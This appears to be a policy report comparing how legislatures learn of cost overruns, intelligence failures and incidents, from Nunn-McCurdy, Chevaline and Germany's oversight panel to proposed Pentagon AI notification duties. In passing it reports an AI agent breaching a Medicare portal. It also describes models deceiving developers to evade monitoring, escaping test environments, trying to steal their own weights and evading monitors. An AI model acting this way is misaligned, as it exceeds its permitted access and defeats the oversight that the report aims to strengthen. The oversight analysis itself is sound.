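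The 2027 act was still a bill when the Congressional Research Service published *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) in July. No section title in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *S. 4784* (2026) mentions Nunn-McCurdy, but one section would withhold money until the Pentagon reports on its use of the software pathway and revises it. Another section concerns price increases. *Senate lawmakers bring back acquisition reforms dropped from final 2026 NDAA* (Obis, 2026) describes a proposal to have contractors report prices that rise by more than 25 percent in a year or 50 percent in five years. Under such a rule, the information would come from the seller, who knows about an increase before the program manager does.

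### Does the notice come too late?

The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) says the law has given Congress a better view of weapon costs. It also reports that, according to some analysts, managers can take steps to avoid reporting a breach, the law doesn't cover the cost of operating a weapon after purchase, and Congress can do little by the time it hears of a breach. A 2025 fact sheet, *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, calls the law "reactive" and criticizes it for letting the defense secretary continue a program however large the overrun.

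The complaint about timing is only partly right. Unit cost is an estimate that includes future spending, so a breach can occur well before most of the money is spent. The Air Force reported the Sentinel breach three years before the planned first flight and before buying any missiles for deployment. Congress had little freedom to act mainly because the Minuteman was aging and the Pentagon had no replacement other than Sentinel. An earlier notice would have helped only if it had come while another option was still practical.

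The objection to the secretary's power is stronger, because critical breaches have rarely led to cancellation. In March 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported 74 breaches, 39 of them critical, in 47 programs since 1997. The Pentagon ended the Navy Area missile defense program in 2001 and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008 after declining to certify them, but it approved most programs that came up for certification. Congress made termination the default in 2009, yet Sentinel continued despite cost growth of 81 percent. Contractors therefore have little reason to fear that a critical breach will end an important program.

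It is harder to tell whether the law prevents overruns. Some managers may cut costs to stay under a threshold, while others may adjust the estimate or the order instead. The number of breaches includes neither kind of program, and the two would look the same to Congress. The clearest evidence of an effect comes after a breach, when the law requires officials to investigate. The Sentinel investigation more than doubled the reported cost growth within six months, and the Pentagon then restructured the program.

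Congress seems to want the law to serve as both a reporting tool and a management tool, according to a Congressional Research Service report quoted by Inside Defense. It has worked better for reporting. Officials have much less room to dispute whether an estimate has grown by 25 percent than whether an operation is a "traditional" military activity, which they can argue about for years. The automatic freeze on contracts also gives them a reason to send the report. Most of the remaining ways to avoid notice depend on decisions made before officials calculate cost growth, such as which programs the law covers, how many units to plan for and when to approve a new baseline.

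## Britain and Germany: the Chevaline program and the Bundestag's oversight panel

Nunn-McCurdy applies only to programs that Congress already knows about, and it works partly because Congress controls money that the president needs. In Britain and Germany the government depends on a majority in parliament, so the members with enough votes to demand disclosure of a secret usually belong to the governing parties. Britain has relied mainly on ministers' willingness to answer questions. Germany has a notification duty for its intelligence services, with no deadline.

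### How Britain kept Chevaline secret

In the 1970s Britain's main nuclear force was four submarines armed with Polaris missiles. As the Soviet Union improved its defenses against such missiles, British governments responded with a secret upgrade, code-named Chevaline, that added decoys and let the missile's payload maneuver in space. Edward Heath's Conservative government decided in principle to pursue the upgrade, and a Labour government approved the main funding in 1974, at an estimated cost of £240 million. A minister gave this history to the House of Lords eight years later, according to Hansard (1982), the official record of parliamentary debates.

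Members of Parliament could tell that some work on Polaris was under way. In June 1979 the new Conservative defense secretary, Francis Pym, told the House of Commons that the government would "continue the programme to modernise the present Polaris force", as Hansard (1979) records. The statement was accurate but left out what the program was building and what it cost.

Pym named Chevaline and disclosed its total cost, about £1,000 million, on 24 January 1980, in what he described as the first Commons debate on nuclear issues in 15 years (Hansard 1980). Development was nearly complete by then, and a week later he added that spending was past its peak, so canceling the program would have saved little by the time members learned its cost.

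Parliament had voted money for Chevaline without knowing what it would buy. British governments request money in annual estimates, which divide spending into broad blocks called votes. In May 1980 Lord Gardiner asked how much Chevaline had cost each year and which vote, sub-vote and item had covered it. The minister named only Vote 2 of the Class I estimates and refused to give annual figures, saying they could reveal the project's phasing and scope (Hansard 1980). Pym had refused a similar request in January, saying the figures would indicate the timetable (Hansard 1980). In 1982 Lord Avebury asked which heading had covered the program before its disclosure. The minister did not answer, and he could not say when Parliament had first heard of the program.

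Inflation explains much, but not all, of the increase in cost. British consumer prices in 1980 were roughly two and a half times their 1974 level, so inflation alone would have raised £240 million to about £600 million. The remaining growth of about two-thirds would have been well past the American threshold for a critical breach. Nobody outside the government could make this comparison in the 1970s because the original estimate was secret too.

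The opposition had little reason to expose the program, because both main parties had advanced it in office and had leaders who had helped keep it secret. Ministers also had a legitimate security reason to withhold a detailed budget, which might have helped Soviet planners judge when the new system would arrive. The case for withholding a rough total was weaker. In the speech that disclosed Chevaline, Pym estimated that a replacement for Polaris would cost £4,000 million to £5,000 million, although the government had not yet chosen one.

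The Ministry of Defence gave the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, an estimate of about £1,000 million for Chevaline in 1981, according to Hansard. In its report the following year, the committee criticized the ministry for not telling Parliament about such a large project, or its rising cost, until 1980. The ministry then began giving the committee a regular statement on the cost and progress of its major projects.

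The statement let the committee notice overruns it did not already suspect. But it rested on an agreement with the ministry, not a statute, and no percentage of cost growth automatically required a review or froze a contract. It also could not reveal overruns on a project that ministers left out of it.

The Public Accounts Committee reviewed the ministry's 2024–25 accounts and found that Parliament was still not getting "sufficient transparency" on nuclear spending, according to UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*. Nuclear programs cost £10.9 billion that year, 18 percent of the defense budget, and the committee called for a new mechanism to examine them.

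### What Britain's intelligence committee can learn

The Intelligence and Security Committee is Britain's closest equivalent to the American intelligence committees. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house appoints its own members. The committee oversees the domestic and foreign intelligence services and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It can examine other government work on intelligence or security only if a memorandum agreed with the prime minister covers that work. A secret AI project in another department could therefore fall outside its remit.

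The Act does not require anyone to notify the committee of an event. The committee can investigate a particular operation if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and is of "significant national interest". Otherwise, it can investigate only if the prime minister asks it to, or by relying on information that officials volunteer. The official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* call this "retrospective oversight".

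The committee has more power when it asks about policy, spending or an operation it may investigate, because the agency must provide the information unless a senior minister refuses. The minister can refuse if the information is sensitive and national security requires withholding it from the committee. Sensitive information includes sources, methods, particular operations, and material from a foreign government that objects to its release. The minister can also withhold anything that could properly be kept from an ordinary parliamentary committee.

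These rules improved on the previous law, which let the heads of the agencies refuse. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014) says the reform gave the committee greater access, including to the agencies' original documents. The prime minister can still remove material from the committee's reports to Parliament if publishing it would harm the agencies' work, but each report must say whether anything has been removed.

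The committee has a strong legal right to request documents, but it cannot use that right when it does not know there is something to request, as a dispute in 2025 showed. The Ministry of Defence had leaked the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, and from September 2023 a court order barred anyone from revealing the leak or the order itself. When the order ended in July 2025, the committee's chairman, Lord Beamish, asked why the government had not told the committee in confidence. He pointed out that ministers cannot withhold material from the committee merely because it is classified.

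### Germany's duty to report significant events

Germany's *Gesetz über die parlamentarische Kontrolle nachrichtendienstlicher Tätigkeit des Bundes* (2009) governs a panel of members elected by the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. Without waiting to be asked, the government must inform the panel "comprehensively" about the general activities of the three federal intelligence services and about events "of particular significance". Reporting on general activities is a standing duty much like the American one, while reporting on significant events is a notification duty with a loosely defined trigger. The panel can also demand a report on any other event.

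The law now gives three examples of significant events:

- major changes in the assessment of Germany's external or internal security;
- events inside an agency that considerably affect how it performs its tasks;
- individual incidents that are the subject of political debate or public reporting.

The third example adds little protection against secrecy, because panel members could already have read about the incident in the newspaper. The second example is the most useful for AI. If an intelligence service built a model that could break into protected networks without human help, the model would probably change the service's work enough to qualify. A similar model built by the armed forces might not qualify, because the law covers military counterintelligence but not the rest of the military.

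The government can refuse to inform the panel if secrecy is necessary to preserve access to intelligence or protect other people's personal rights, or if the information concerns the government's internal decision-making. The responsible minister must explain the refusal to the panel. This safeguard is useful only if the government admits that it has something to withhold. If the government judges an event insignificant, it does not have to explain why it didn't inform the panel, because it never formally refused.

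The panel has strong powers once it suspects a problem. It can demand original files, question officials and enter the services' offices at any time. Employees can bring it concerns about their service without going through their superiors. But in a 2020 motion, the opposition Free Democrats argued that the panel depended on tips from the services or the media to discover problems, and then on the government for information about them (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020).

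### The spying on allies that the panel heard about late

The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, filters communications using search terms such as telephone numbers and email addresses. In spring 2013 staff in its technical department discussed the fact that some of these terms targeted people and institutions in allied countries. That October the United States faced accusations of tapping Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, and she said publicly that spying among friends was unacceptable. Late that month the BND's president told the head of her office about the BND's own allied targets. The head of the office ordered the BND to stop most of this surveillance.

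The government did not properly inform the panel until 15 October 2015, almost two years later. *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2016), the panel's public account of the affair, lists several earlier opportunities to inform it. The panel had discussed Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 and 2014, but officials gave no hint that the BND's own search terms might be a problem. In March 2015 the BND briefed the head of the chancellor's office again. Two officials had passages on the subject in their notes for the panel's meeting that May, but the panel received only a rudimentary account.

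The panel then investigated for four months, reviewing a list of about 3,300 targets with links to European Union or NATO countries and examining samples in detail. It concluded that about a third were very probably lawful, including some connected with crisis regions. It could not judge the rest as a group, but it thought a sizable number of the targets on the list were probably unlawful, including leading politicians and ministry staff in partner countries.

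In July 2016 the panel published its finding that the government's "very late and incomplete" report had breached its duty to inform the panel. The finding was clearer than the one Congress reached on the Iran arms sales, even though the German law also set no fixed deadline. The government had little defense because the delay was long and the matter was obviously politically sensitive. The panel could not determine from the files or interviews why the government had kept quiet.

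The governing parties had introduced a reform bill on 5 July, the day before the panel approved its account for publication. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur weiteren Fortentwicklung der parlamentarischen Kontrolle der Nachrichtendienste* (2016) added the three examples of significant events. Its explanatory notes cite repeated disagreements about what counted as significant and the panel's 2006 complaint about late reporting. They do not give the BND's search terms as a reason for the examples, so the case may have added to the pressure for reform without causing this change.

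Better examples alone would probably not have prevented the delay. The panel had adopted its own description of significant events in 2014, but the government still waited until October 2015. The bill's other changes may matter more. It created a full-time commissioner to investigate for the panel, required annual public hearings with the heads of the services, and strengthened protection for employees who report problems. The drafters noted that the panel needed more staff to oversee technical surveillance. By February 2025 it had 33 staff, some of them in a unit that covered the services' technical capabilities.

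Reporting seems to have improved, although the evidence comes from a panel that can judge only what it eventually discovers. The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Kontrolltätigkeit* (2025) covers October 2023 to February 2025 and concludes that the government met its legal duties. The government formally refused information in a few cases, heavily redacted some files, and was sometimes slow to report on matters under criminal investigation. It removed most of the redactions after the panel asked again.

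### Who decides that an event is significant

British and German law both use significance as a test. In Britain, the test limits what the committee may investigate, and the prime minister must agree that a matter meets it. The German government must report significant events to the panel, but it makes the first decision about which events qualify. Even the panel's favorable 2025 report says that the government had informed it about events that were relevant "from its point of view", meaning the government's.

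| Law | Who makes the first judgment | What legislators can do if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, past operations | The committee and the prime minister jointly | Ask for voluntary information |
| Germany, significant events | The government, guided by three examples | Demand a report and files, publish a finding of breach, or go to court |
| United States, significant intelligence activities | The intelligence agency | Hold hearings or threaten the agency's budget |
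| United States, weapon costs | A service secretary, by comparing estimates with fixed percentages | Question the estimate, or change the program's funding |

The German panel has tried to take part of this judgment away from the government. The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's rules of procedure (*Geschäftsordnung*, 2018) treat every intelligence topic discussed at the regular intelligence briefing in the chancellor's office as significant. Because this trigger relies on the government's own behavior, officials would find it hard to argue that a test result mattered enough for the chancellor's office but not for the panel. However, the panel's internal rules may not bind the government, and officials could keep an awkward subject off the briefing's agenda.

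The panel's power to go to court is also hard to use in practice. Germany's Constitutional Court can settle disputes between the panel and the government, which the American covert action law does not provide for, but at least two-thirds of the panel's members must bring the case. That meant nine of the 13 members on the 2022 to 2025 panel, so opposition members would normally need members from the governing parties to join them in suing the government. Publicly finding a breach is similarly difficult because it requires two-thirds of the members present, though the panel managed it in 2016.

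American covert action law largely avoids this problem because every finding requires notice, however small the operation, and significance matters only when an approved operation changes. An AI statute could likewise require notice of every signed authorization for a large training run and reserve words such as "significant" for unexpected results. For those results, the German case suggests that the statute should list examples and also let legislators inspect files. Once the panel had the files, it established within months what had happened, but the law had set no deadline for the government to tell it that there was anything to look for.

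## Incident notices: breaches, failures and AI anomalies

Thefts, break-ins and AI agents ignoring their instructions have no signed authorization to start the reporting deadline, so it has to run from the discovery of the incident. Officials may later disagree about when that was. Early reports are often wrong, so an agency can plausibly say it is waiting for better information. The agency may also have caused the incident, which gives it a reason to judge the incident minor. Planned milestones raise fewer of these difficulties.

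Four American duties show how differently Congress has handled incidents.

| Duty | What counts | Deadline | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major cyber incidents | Whatever the president's budget office defines as major | 7 days from a "reasonable basis to conclude" that one has occurred | Oversight, homeland security, science and commerce committees, and those that authorize and fund the agency |
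| Significant intelligence failures | Failures that are extensive, continuing or likely to seriously affect national security | None in the statute; 14 days from the agency's final decision under a directive | Intelligence committees |
| Security failures in defense programs | Failures that the defense secretary considers likely to cause significant harm | 30 days from the Pentagon's determination that one has occurred | Armed services committees |
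| Abnormal occurrences in the civilian nuclear industry | Unscheduled events that the regulator determines are significant for public health or safety | Annual report | Congress as a whole |

### Who decides what counts

Of the four duties, the duty to report cyber incidents has the best deadline. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, an agency must report within seven days of having enough evidence of an incident, so it cannot wait for certainty or for a senior official's decision. It must send further information within a "reasonable period" of discovering it. The agency must also include the incident in an annual report and describe how it had assessed the risk beforehand.

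The weak part of this duty is the definition of a major incident. Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to decide which incidents are major, and agencies need not notify Congress of the rest, as *Senate Report 117-274* points out. OMB's 2015 guidance included a threshold of 10,000 affected people or records, which OMB later raised to 100,000 people without needing Congress's consent. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to draw on it for them. If hackers stole a classified AI model, officials could dispute whether OMB's definition applied.

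Agencies have disagreed even about the same attack. In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had entered federal networks through SolarWinds software updates. The Commerce Department notified Congress within seven days of discovering the attack. The Department of Health and Human Services did not declare a major incident, and one of its officials told senators that the department had confirmed this decision with OMB and the government's cybersecurity agency. According to MeriTalk, Senator Rob Portman replied that "to me, this was definitely a major incident".

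The intelligence duty has more detailed criteria. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires a written report of any "significant intelligence failure" but does not set a deadline in days. *Congressional Notification*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives examples, including a large loss of classified information, a potentially pervasive failure of a collection system, and major analytical errors that significantly affect policy. An AI system that invented sources for months could meet the last description. Under the directive, agencies should notify the committees when in doubt, and may start with an oral notice if the written one is not ready. But the 14-day period starts only when the agency itself decides to report.

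Congress created the Pentagon's duty in 1999. Under the U.S. Code's *Notice to congressional committees of certain security and counterintelligence failures*, the defense secretary judges the likely harm, and the 30-day notice period begins only when the department determines that a failure has taken place. One clause worth copying prevents the Pentagon from using the section to withhold information on the grounds that telling the armed services committees would be an unauthorized disclosure.

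A separate, much stricter rule requires the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees within 72 hours of a confirmed theft or loss of certain weapons, including handguns and hand grenades. Congress could write such a rule because officials can count weapons and don't need to judge whether a missing one is significant. A similar rule would suit the theft of an AI model's weights, since a thief could use the weights to run the model. The laboratory would have to report any confirmed unauthorized copying of a listed model's weights, regardless of how harmful the secretary thought it was.

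The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and radioactive materials, to report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress. The Commission has turned the statute's broad definition into published criteria, some of them numerical, such as an unintended radiation dose of 250 millisieverts or more to an adult. Congress receives only an annual list, but the Commission must try to publish the date, place, nature and probable consequences of each occurrence within 15 days. It adds the causes and remedies when it knows them. Most of these reports concern hospitals and companies that the Commission regulates, so it has less reason to underreport than an agency reporting its own mistakes. A government laboratory that trained a frontier model might have no comparable regulator.

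### A breach reported to Congress 79 days late

In October 2015 an employee leaving the Florida office of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, took a large amount of sensitive data on a portable drive. According to the House Science Committee, the breach occurred on 15 October and the agency learned of it on 23 October. *The FDIC's Process for Identifying and Reporting Major Information Security Incidents* (2016), a report by the agency's inspector general, found that officials took more than four weeks to determine that the incident was a breach.

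They then decided that it was not major, because various factors had reduced the risk of harm. The auditors replied that those factors were irrelevant because OMB's definition did not list them. According to excerpts in beSpacific's *OIG Audit of FDIC Info System Security Issues*, the auditors found that there were reasonable grounds to call the incident major as of 2 December 2015, which made 9 December the deadline for notifying Congress. They told the agency's chief information officer this on 19 February 2016, and the agency notified Congress a week later, 79 days late.

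The notice also understated the breach, which exposed the information of more than 71,000 people and entities, seven times the number first given to Congress, according to The Washington Times. The House committee accused the agency of having "deliberately evaded" oversight. In 2018 the FDIC OIG found that the agency had missed the seven-day limit for other incidents, even after it was apparent that they might have affected more than 10,000 people or records. In one case the agency listed a serious breach alongside lesser ones in its annual report and left out how sensitive the data was.

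The agency missed the fixed deadline, but the deadline let the auditors say exactly when the agency had broken the law. The notice came only after the auditors intervened, which shows the value of an inspector general who can apply the definition independently. Under the later threshold of 100,000 people, the agency could have made a better case for not reporting, because a breach of 71,000 records would no longer qualify on numbers alone.

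### What AI companies must report

California, New York and the European Union have defined incidents specifically for AI. Their laws apply to companies, which report these incidents to regulators or other officials.

| Law | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
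| New York | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| European Union | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" for the most capable general models; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

Under California's definition, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company would not have to report a theft if the thief had not yet used the model. Another part of the definition, more useful for a government program, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies even if nobody has been hurt, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code is stricter about stolen weights and asks companies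 to report a serious cybersecurity breach of this kind within five days.

New York's law shows why it matters when a reporting deadline starts. Under the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours began when a company learned of an incident, or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the law that December, and the announcement described 72 hours from "determining" that an incident had occurred. At the FDIC, more than two months passed between those two points.

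None of these laws would do much to inform Congress about a government AI program. The European law exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and American states generally cannot regulate federal agencies. Even California's own legislators are due to receive only an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

### The Pentagon's proposed AI incident program

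In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed an AI incident program for the Pentagon itself. The text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits;
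- materially degrades performance in real or realistic conditions;
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

This is much broader than California's definition because it includes near misses. It also covers development and testing, so a model that escaped its test environment would qualify even before deployment. (Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill has its own definition of "covered incident".) Staff would have to report incidents promptly to a designated official, who would decide whether each one needed a department-wide, program-level or local response. The most serious would require a written plan, and the department would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before using the system again. Employees and contractors who reported in good faith would be protected from retaliation.

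Congress would receive far less. From 2027 to 2031, the defense committees would get an annual report with the number and categories of incidents and a summary of trends. The Pentagon could comply by listing "one incident requiring a department-wide response" many months after it happened and describing it only in general terms.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since the program borrows from safety reporting systems that avoid punishment, and engineers might report fewer near misses if each report went straight to a congressional committee. But Congress could leave near misses in the annual report and require prompt notice of every incident in the department-wide category. Officials would then have a reason to put incidents in a lower category, so the committees would also need access to the records of incidents classed as program-level.

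In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley called the program the first of its kind but found many details vague. The program's adoption depended on the negotiated defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee released that bill on 8 December, as Smith reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the released text still includes the program.

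### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the Australian government's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

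California's definition would probably not have covered the breach, because it caused no known death or injury. The European definition might have covered a similar breach in Europe if it violated laws protecting fundamental rights. The House definition would easily have covered the breach if the agent had belonged to the Pentagon, since breaking into a health portal is presumably outside the agent's approved limits.

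The case also shows a gap in any duty that applies only to agencies. Suppose a contractor's agent broke into an American agency's portal in June and the contractor told the agency in September. The agency could notify Congress within seven days and comply fully with the law, even though Congress would hear about the breach about three months late. An AI statute would need to set a deadline for contractors too, perhaps 24 hours, and agencies would have to write it into their contracts. Even that would not help with incidents the contractor had not noticed.

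### Automatic flags and false alarms

Software could reduce the delay by reporting some incidents automatically. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes keeping comprehensive logs of government AI use and automatically flagging suspicious behavior to oversight bodies, ideally ones similar to congressional committees or the courts that approve foreign intelligence surveillance. The post argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they "think out loud" and create records that other AI systems can check.

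An automatic flag could reach Washington in seconds and would not depend on a laboratory manager's willingness to report bad news. In 1949, the Argonne laboratory and the Chicago office took six weeks to tell Washington about the missing uranium.

False alarms would probably be the main practical problem, and the post does not discuss them. Suppose an agency's AI agents complete a million tasks a day, and in ten of them an agent tries to get around a safeguard. A monitor that catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every thousand harmless tasks would produce about 1,009 flags a day, 1,000 of them false. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one harmless task in 100,000, there would be about 19 flags a day, and roughly half would be real. A committee with a few cleared aides could not investigate even 19 flags a day.

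The agency could cut the number further by making the monitor less sensitive, but then it would be choosing how much Congress learned, much as OMB does when it sets the threshold for a major incident. Sending the flags to the agency's inspector general would be better, though the inspector general would need technical staff to sort them. The committees would receive prompt notice of confirmed cases, along with monthly totals and a record of every change to the monitor's settings. Their aides could also examine a random sample of the dismissed flags. If a tenth of the sample were real, the committees would know the sorting was poor without reading every flag.

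Flags would still miss some incidents, because monitors are built to detect behavior their designers expected, and a capable model might evade them. Human reports would remain necessary, along with protection for the people who make them.

### A short notice, then a full report

The existing rules support a two-stage notice. The cyber law requires a first notice and later additions, the intelligence directive permits an oral notice before the written one, and the nuclear regulator publishes basic facts before causes. Under the European code, the most precise of these, companies update their initial report at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

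A state AI program's first notice could be due seven days after anyone responsible for the system, including a contractor, has a reasonable basis to believe an incident has occurred. Officials should not be able to postpone the notice by waiting for the agency head's determination. One page would be enough to identify the system, describe what staff believe happened, say whether it is still happening, and list what they do not yet know.

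A fuller report could follow 30 days later, even if the investigation is unfinished, describing the cause, the damage and the safeguards that failed. It should also correct the first notice, since a seven-fold error like the FDIC's matters less if the law sets a date for fixing it. The cyber law sets only a "reasonable period" for this second report, which gives an embarrassed agency too much room to delay.

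Some incidents reported early will turn out to be harmless, and members may repeat or act on facts that later prove wrong. The statute could limit the damage by providing that a first notice is not an admission of fault, and by letting an agency withdraw a notice with a short written explanation. Even if an agency withdrew most of its notices, the committee would have little extra to read, and its staff could use the explanations of what the agency had ruled out to question later decisions not to report.

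## AI notice rules in American defense law and bills, 2025 to 2026

Congress has started writing rules on what the Pentagon must tell it about AI, mostly in or alongside the annual defense act. The enacted rules cover waivers, model assessments and a report due on a fixed date. The closest thing to a capability trigger is in a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, under which an unexpected jump in a model's abilities could be enough to require a notice.

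### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 defense act on 18 December 2025. It has more than 3,000 pages, and AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls it the most comprehensive defense act on AI so far.

Section 1061 requires notice of waivers under the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and sets up a review process for these weapons. A waiver is a good trigger for notice because an official has to grant it, which creates a dated decision to report. But section 1061 doesn't cover weapons that pass the normal review or hacking models that officials do not regard as autonomous weapons, because neither needs a waiver. The Pentagon also wrote the policy, so it could reduce the number of waivers by relaxing the requirements.

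Section 1533 covers the assessment of AI models. A rule requiring notice when a model reaches a capability milestone would depend on such assessments, but assessing a model is separate from reporting the result to Congress.

Section 1535 created the AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior Pentagon officials. Its work includes analyzing what America's adversaries are doing with AI, such as any pursuit of artificial general intelligence, and developing defenses against it. According to Harper (2025), the deputy defense secretary must report the group's findings to the congressional defense committees by 31 January 2027, along with an assessment of the resources the Pentagon needs for AI.

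Although the report is due only once, its forecast could still help legislators later. If the Pentagon predicted that an ability was five years away and it appeared in one, the committees would know the prediction had been wrong and could ask why. But the report does not replace a duty to notify. If a Pentagon contractor built a system in February 2027 that officials agreed was artificial general intelligence, the deadline would have passed, and the reporting requirement Harper describes would not call for a second report.

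### Notice before deployment in the Gillibrand bill

U.S. Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) contains separate notification duties for planned deployments and for incidents.

The notice duty for deployments would apply to "high-consequence" uses of AI. The defense secretary would have to keep a list of these uses, including support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, some analysis of people in the United States, and cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. The secretary could add others. The list would also include choosing targets for nuclear weapons or launching them, although another section of the bill would ban both uses of AI.

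The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or an official ranked under secretary or higher would have to approve such an application in writing before the military used it in a real mission. The approving official would first have to ensure that the Pentagon had tested the application realistically, reviewed its legality, recorded its known failure modes, and given operators a way to shut it down. The secretary would then have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before the deployment.

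The notice would have to describe the application and its mission, summarize the tests, explain the safeguards, and identify the people accountable for its use. This is a clear improvement on the 30-day notice for special access programs, because the law doesn't specify what that notice must contain. An aide could compare the test summary with the mission and ask, for example, why the Pentagon had tested a targeting system only in deserts before deploying it in a city.

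In "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security", the secretary could instead notify the committees up to 48 hours after the deployment, with a statement of the reasons. Almost any urgent operation might meet that description. But the committees would hear at most 17 days later than under the normal rule, whereas a president who delays notice of a covert action faces no fixed deadline.

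The wording of the trigger is a more serious weakness. Notice is due before the initial deployment of "a category" of application, not before each new application in it. If the Pentagon notified Congress about a modest program that recommends targets to analysts, it could later replace that program with a far more capable one without another notice, because the category would be the same. For a category already in use when the bill became law, officials could argue that the initial deployment had already happened and that no notice would ever be due.

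Notifying Congress only once per category makes practical sense because a 15-day wait for every update would leave troops using old models. Congress could avoid that delay by requiring the wait only for the first system in a category, and prompt notice without a wait for any later system that differs materially from the one it was told about.

The duty also excludes testing, training and experiments in a controlled environment. A military laboratory could therefore use a model to do its own research for a year without notifying anyone, if the model supported no real mission. The bill would cover this kind of internal deployment only if something happened that counted as an incident.

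### When a model's abilities increase

The bill defines a "covered incident" to include the theft of a model's weights, attempted theft by the model itself, foreign spying, tampering with training data, and the discovery of a serious security flaw. The definition also covers "materially concerning model behavior", and the bill's examples of such behavior bring it close to a capability trigger. They include materially increased capability for cyber offense, capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, automated research "toward increasingly powerful artificial systems", deception, and unauthorized autonomous action.

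Companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon would have to report the theft of weights, spying, tampering and similar breaches within 72 hours of discovering them, and security flaws and concerning behavior within seven days. The seven-day period would start when the company discovered behavior that the Pentagon's guidance listed or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material", so a company could not postpone it by declining to decide whether the behavior mattered. The secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees, and would have the same deadline for incidents that the Pentagon discovered itself.

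The table follows several events through these rules, assuming that the bill had become law.

| Event | Notice to the armed services committees |
|---|---|
| A company discovers that its designated frontier model can break into protected networks | Within 14 days of the discovery |
| The company had already described this ability in a Pentagon briefing | Arguably none |
| Thieves copy the model's weights | Within 10 days of the company's discovery |
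| A Pentagon laboratory discovers the ability in its own model | Within 7 days, though lawyers could dispute it |
| An Energy Department laboratory discovers the ability in its own model | None |
| Commanders plan the first use of AI in its category against a foreign network | At least 15 days before |
| Commanders plan to use a much stronger successor | Arguably none |

The second row shows the most damaging gap. Concerning behavior counts only if it "was not previously disclosed to the Department". This sensibly spares contractors from reporting the same fact twice, but it is badly designed as a rule for informing Congress, because a notification duty should cover exactly what the Pentagon knows and legislators do not. For example, a company could mention in a routine technical briefing that it expected its next model to be much better at hacking. When the model arrived, the company might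 not have to report this, which might leave the Pentagon with nothing to pass on to Congress.

The exclusion could cause even more trouble for the Pentagon's own models. If laboratory staff described a new ability in a weekly progress report, a lawyer could argue that they had disclosed it to the department before anyone treated it as an incident. Congress could fix this with a small wording change that limits the exclusion to behavior already disclosed to the committees.

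The defense secretary would also decide which models count as "frontier" models, in consultation with the Pentagon's chief AI officer and the commerce secretary. Only a company with at least one designated model would have to report incidents, but its duty would cover every model it developed or provided. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress of incidents it discovered itself, regardless of designation, but the company that trained a model will usually notice a new ability first.

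The bill also does not say what an increase should be measured against. Officials could compare each version of a model only with the previous one and argue that no single increase was material, much as resetting the baseline hid overruns in weapons programs.

Only the armed services committees would receive these notices. The intelligence and appropriations committees would not, even though the bill would cover the National Security Agency's models. The bill would not apply to the Energy Department, which runs the Genesis Mission.

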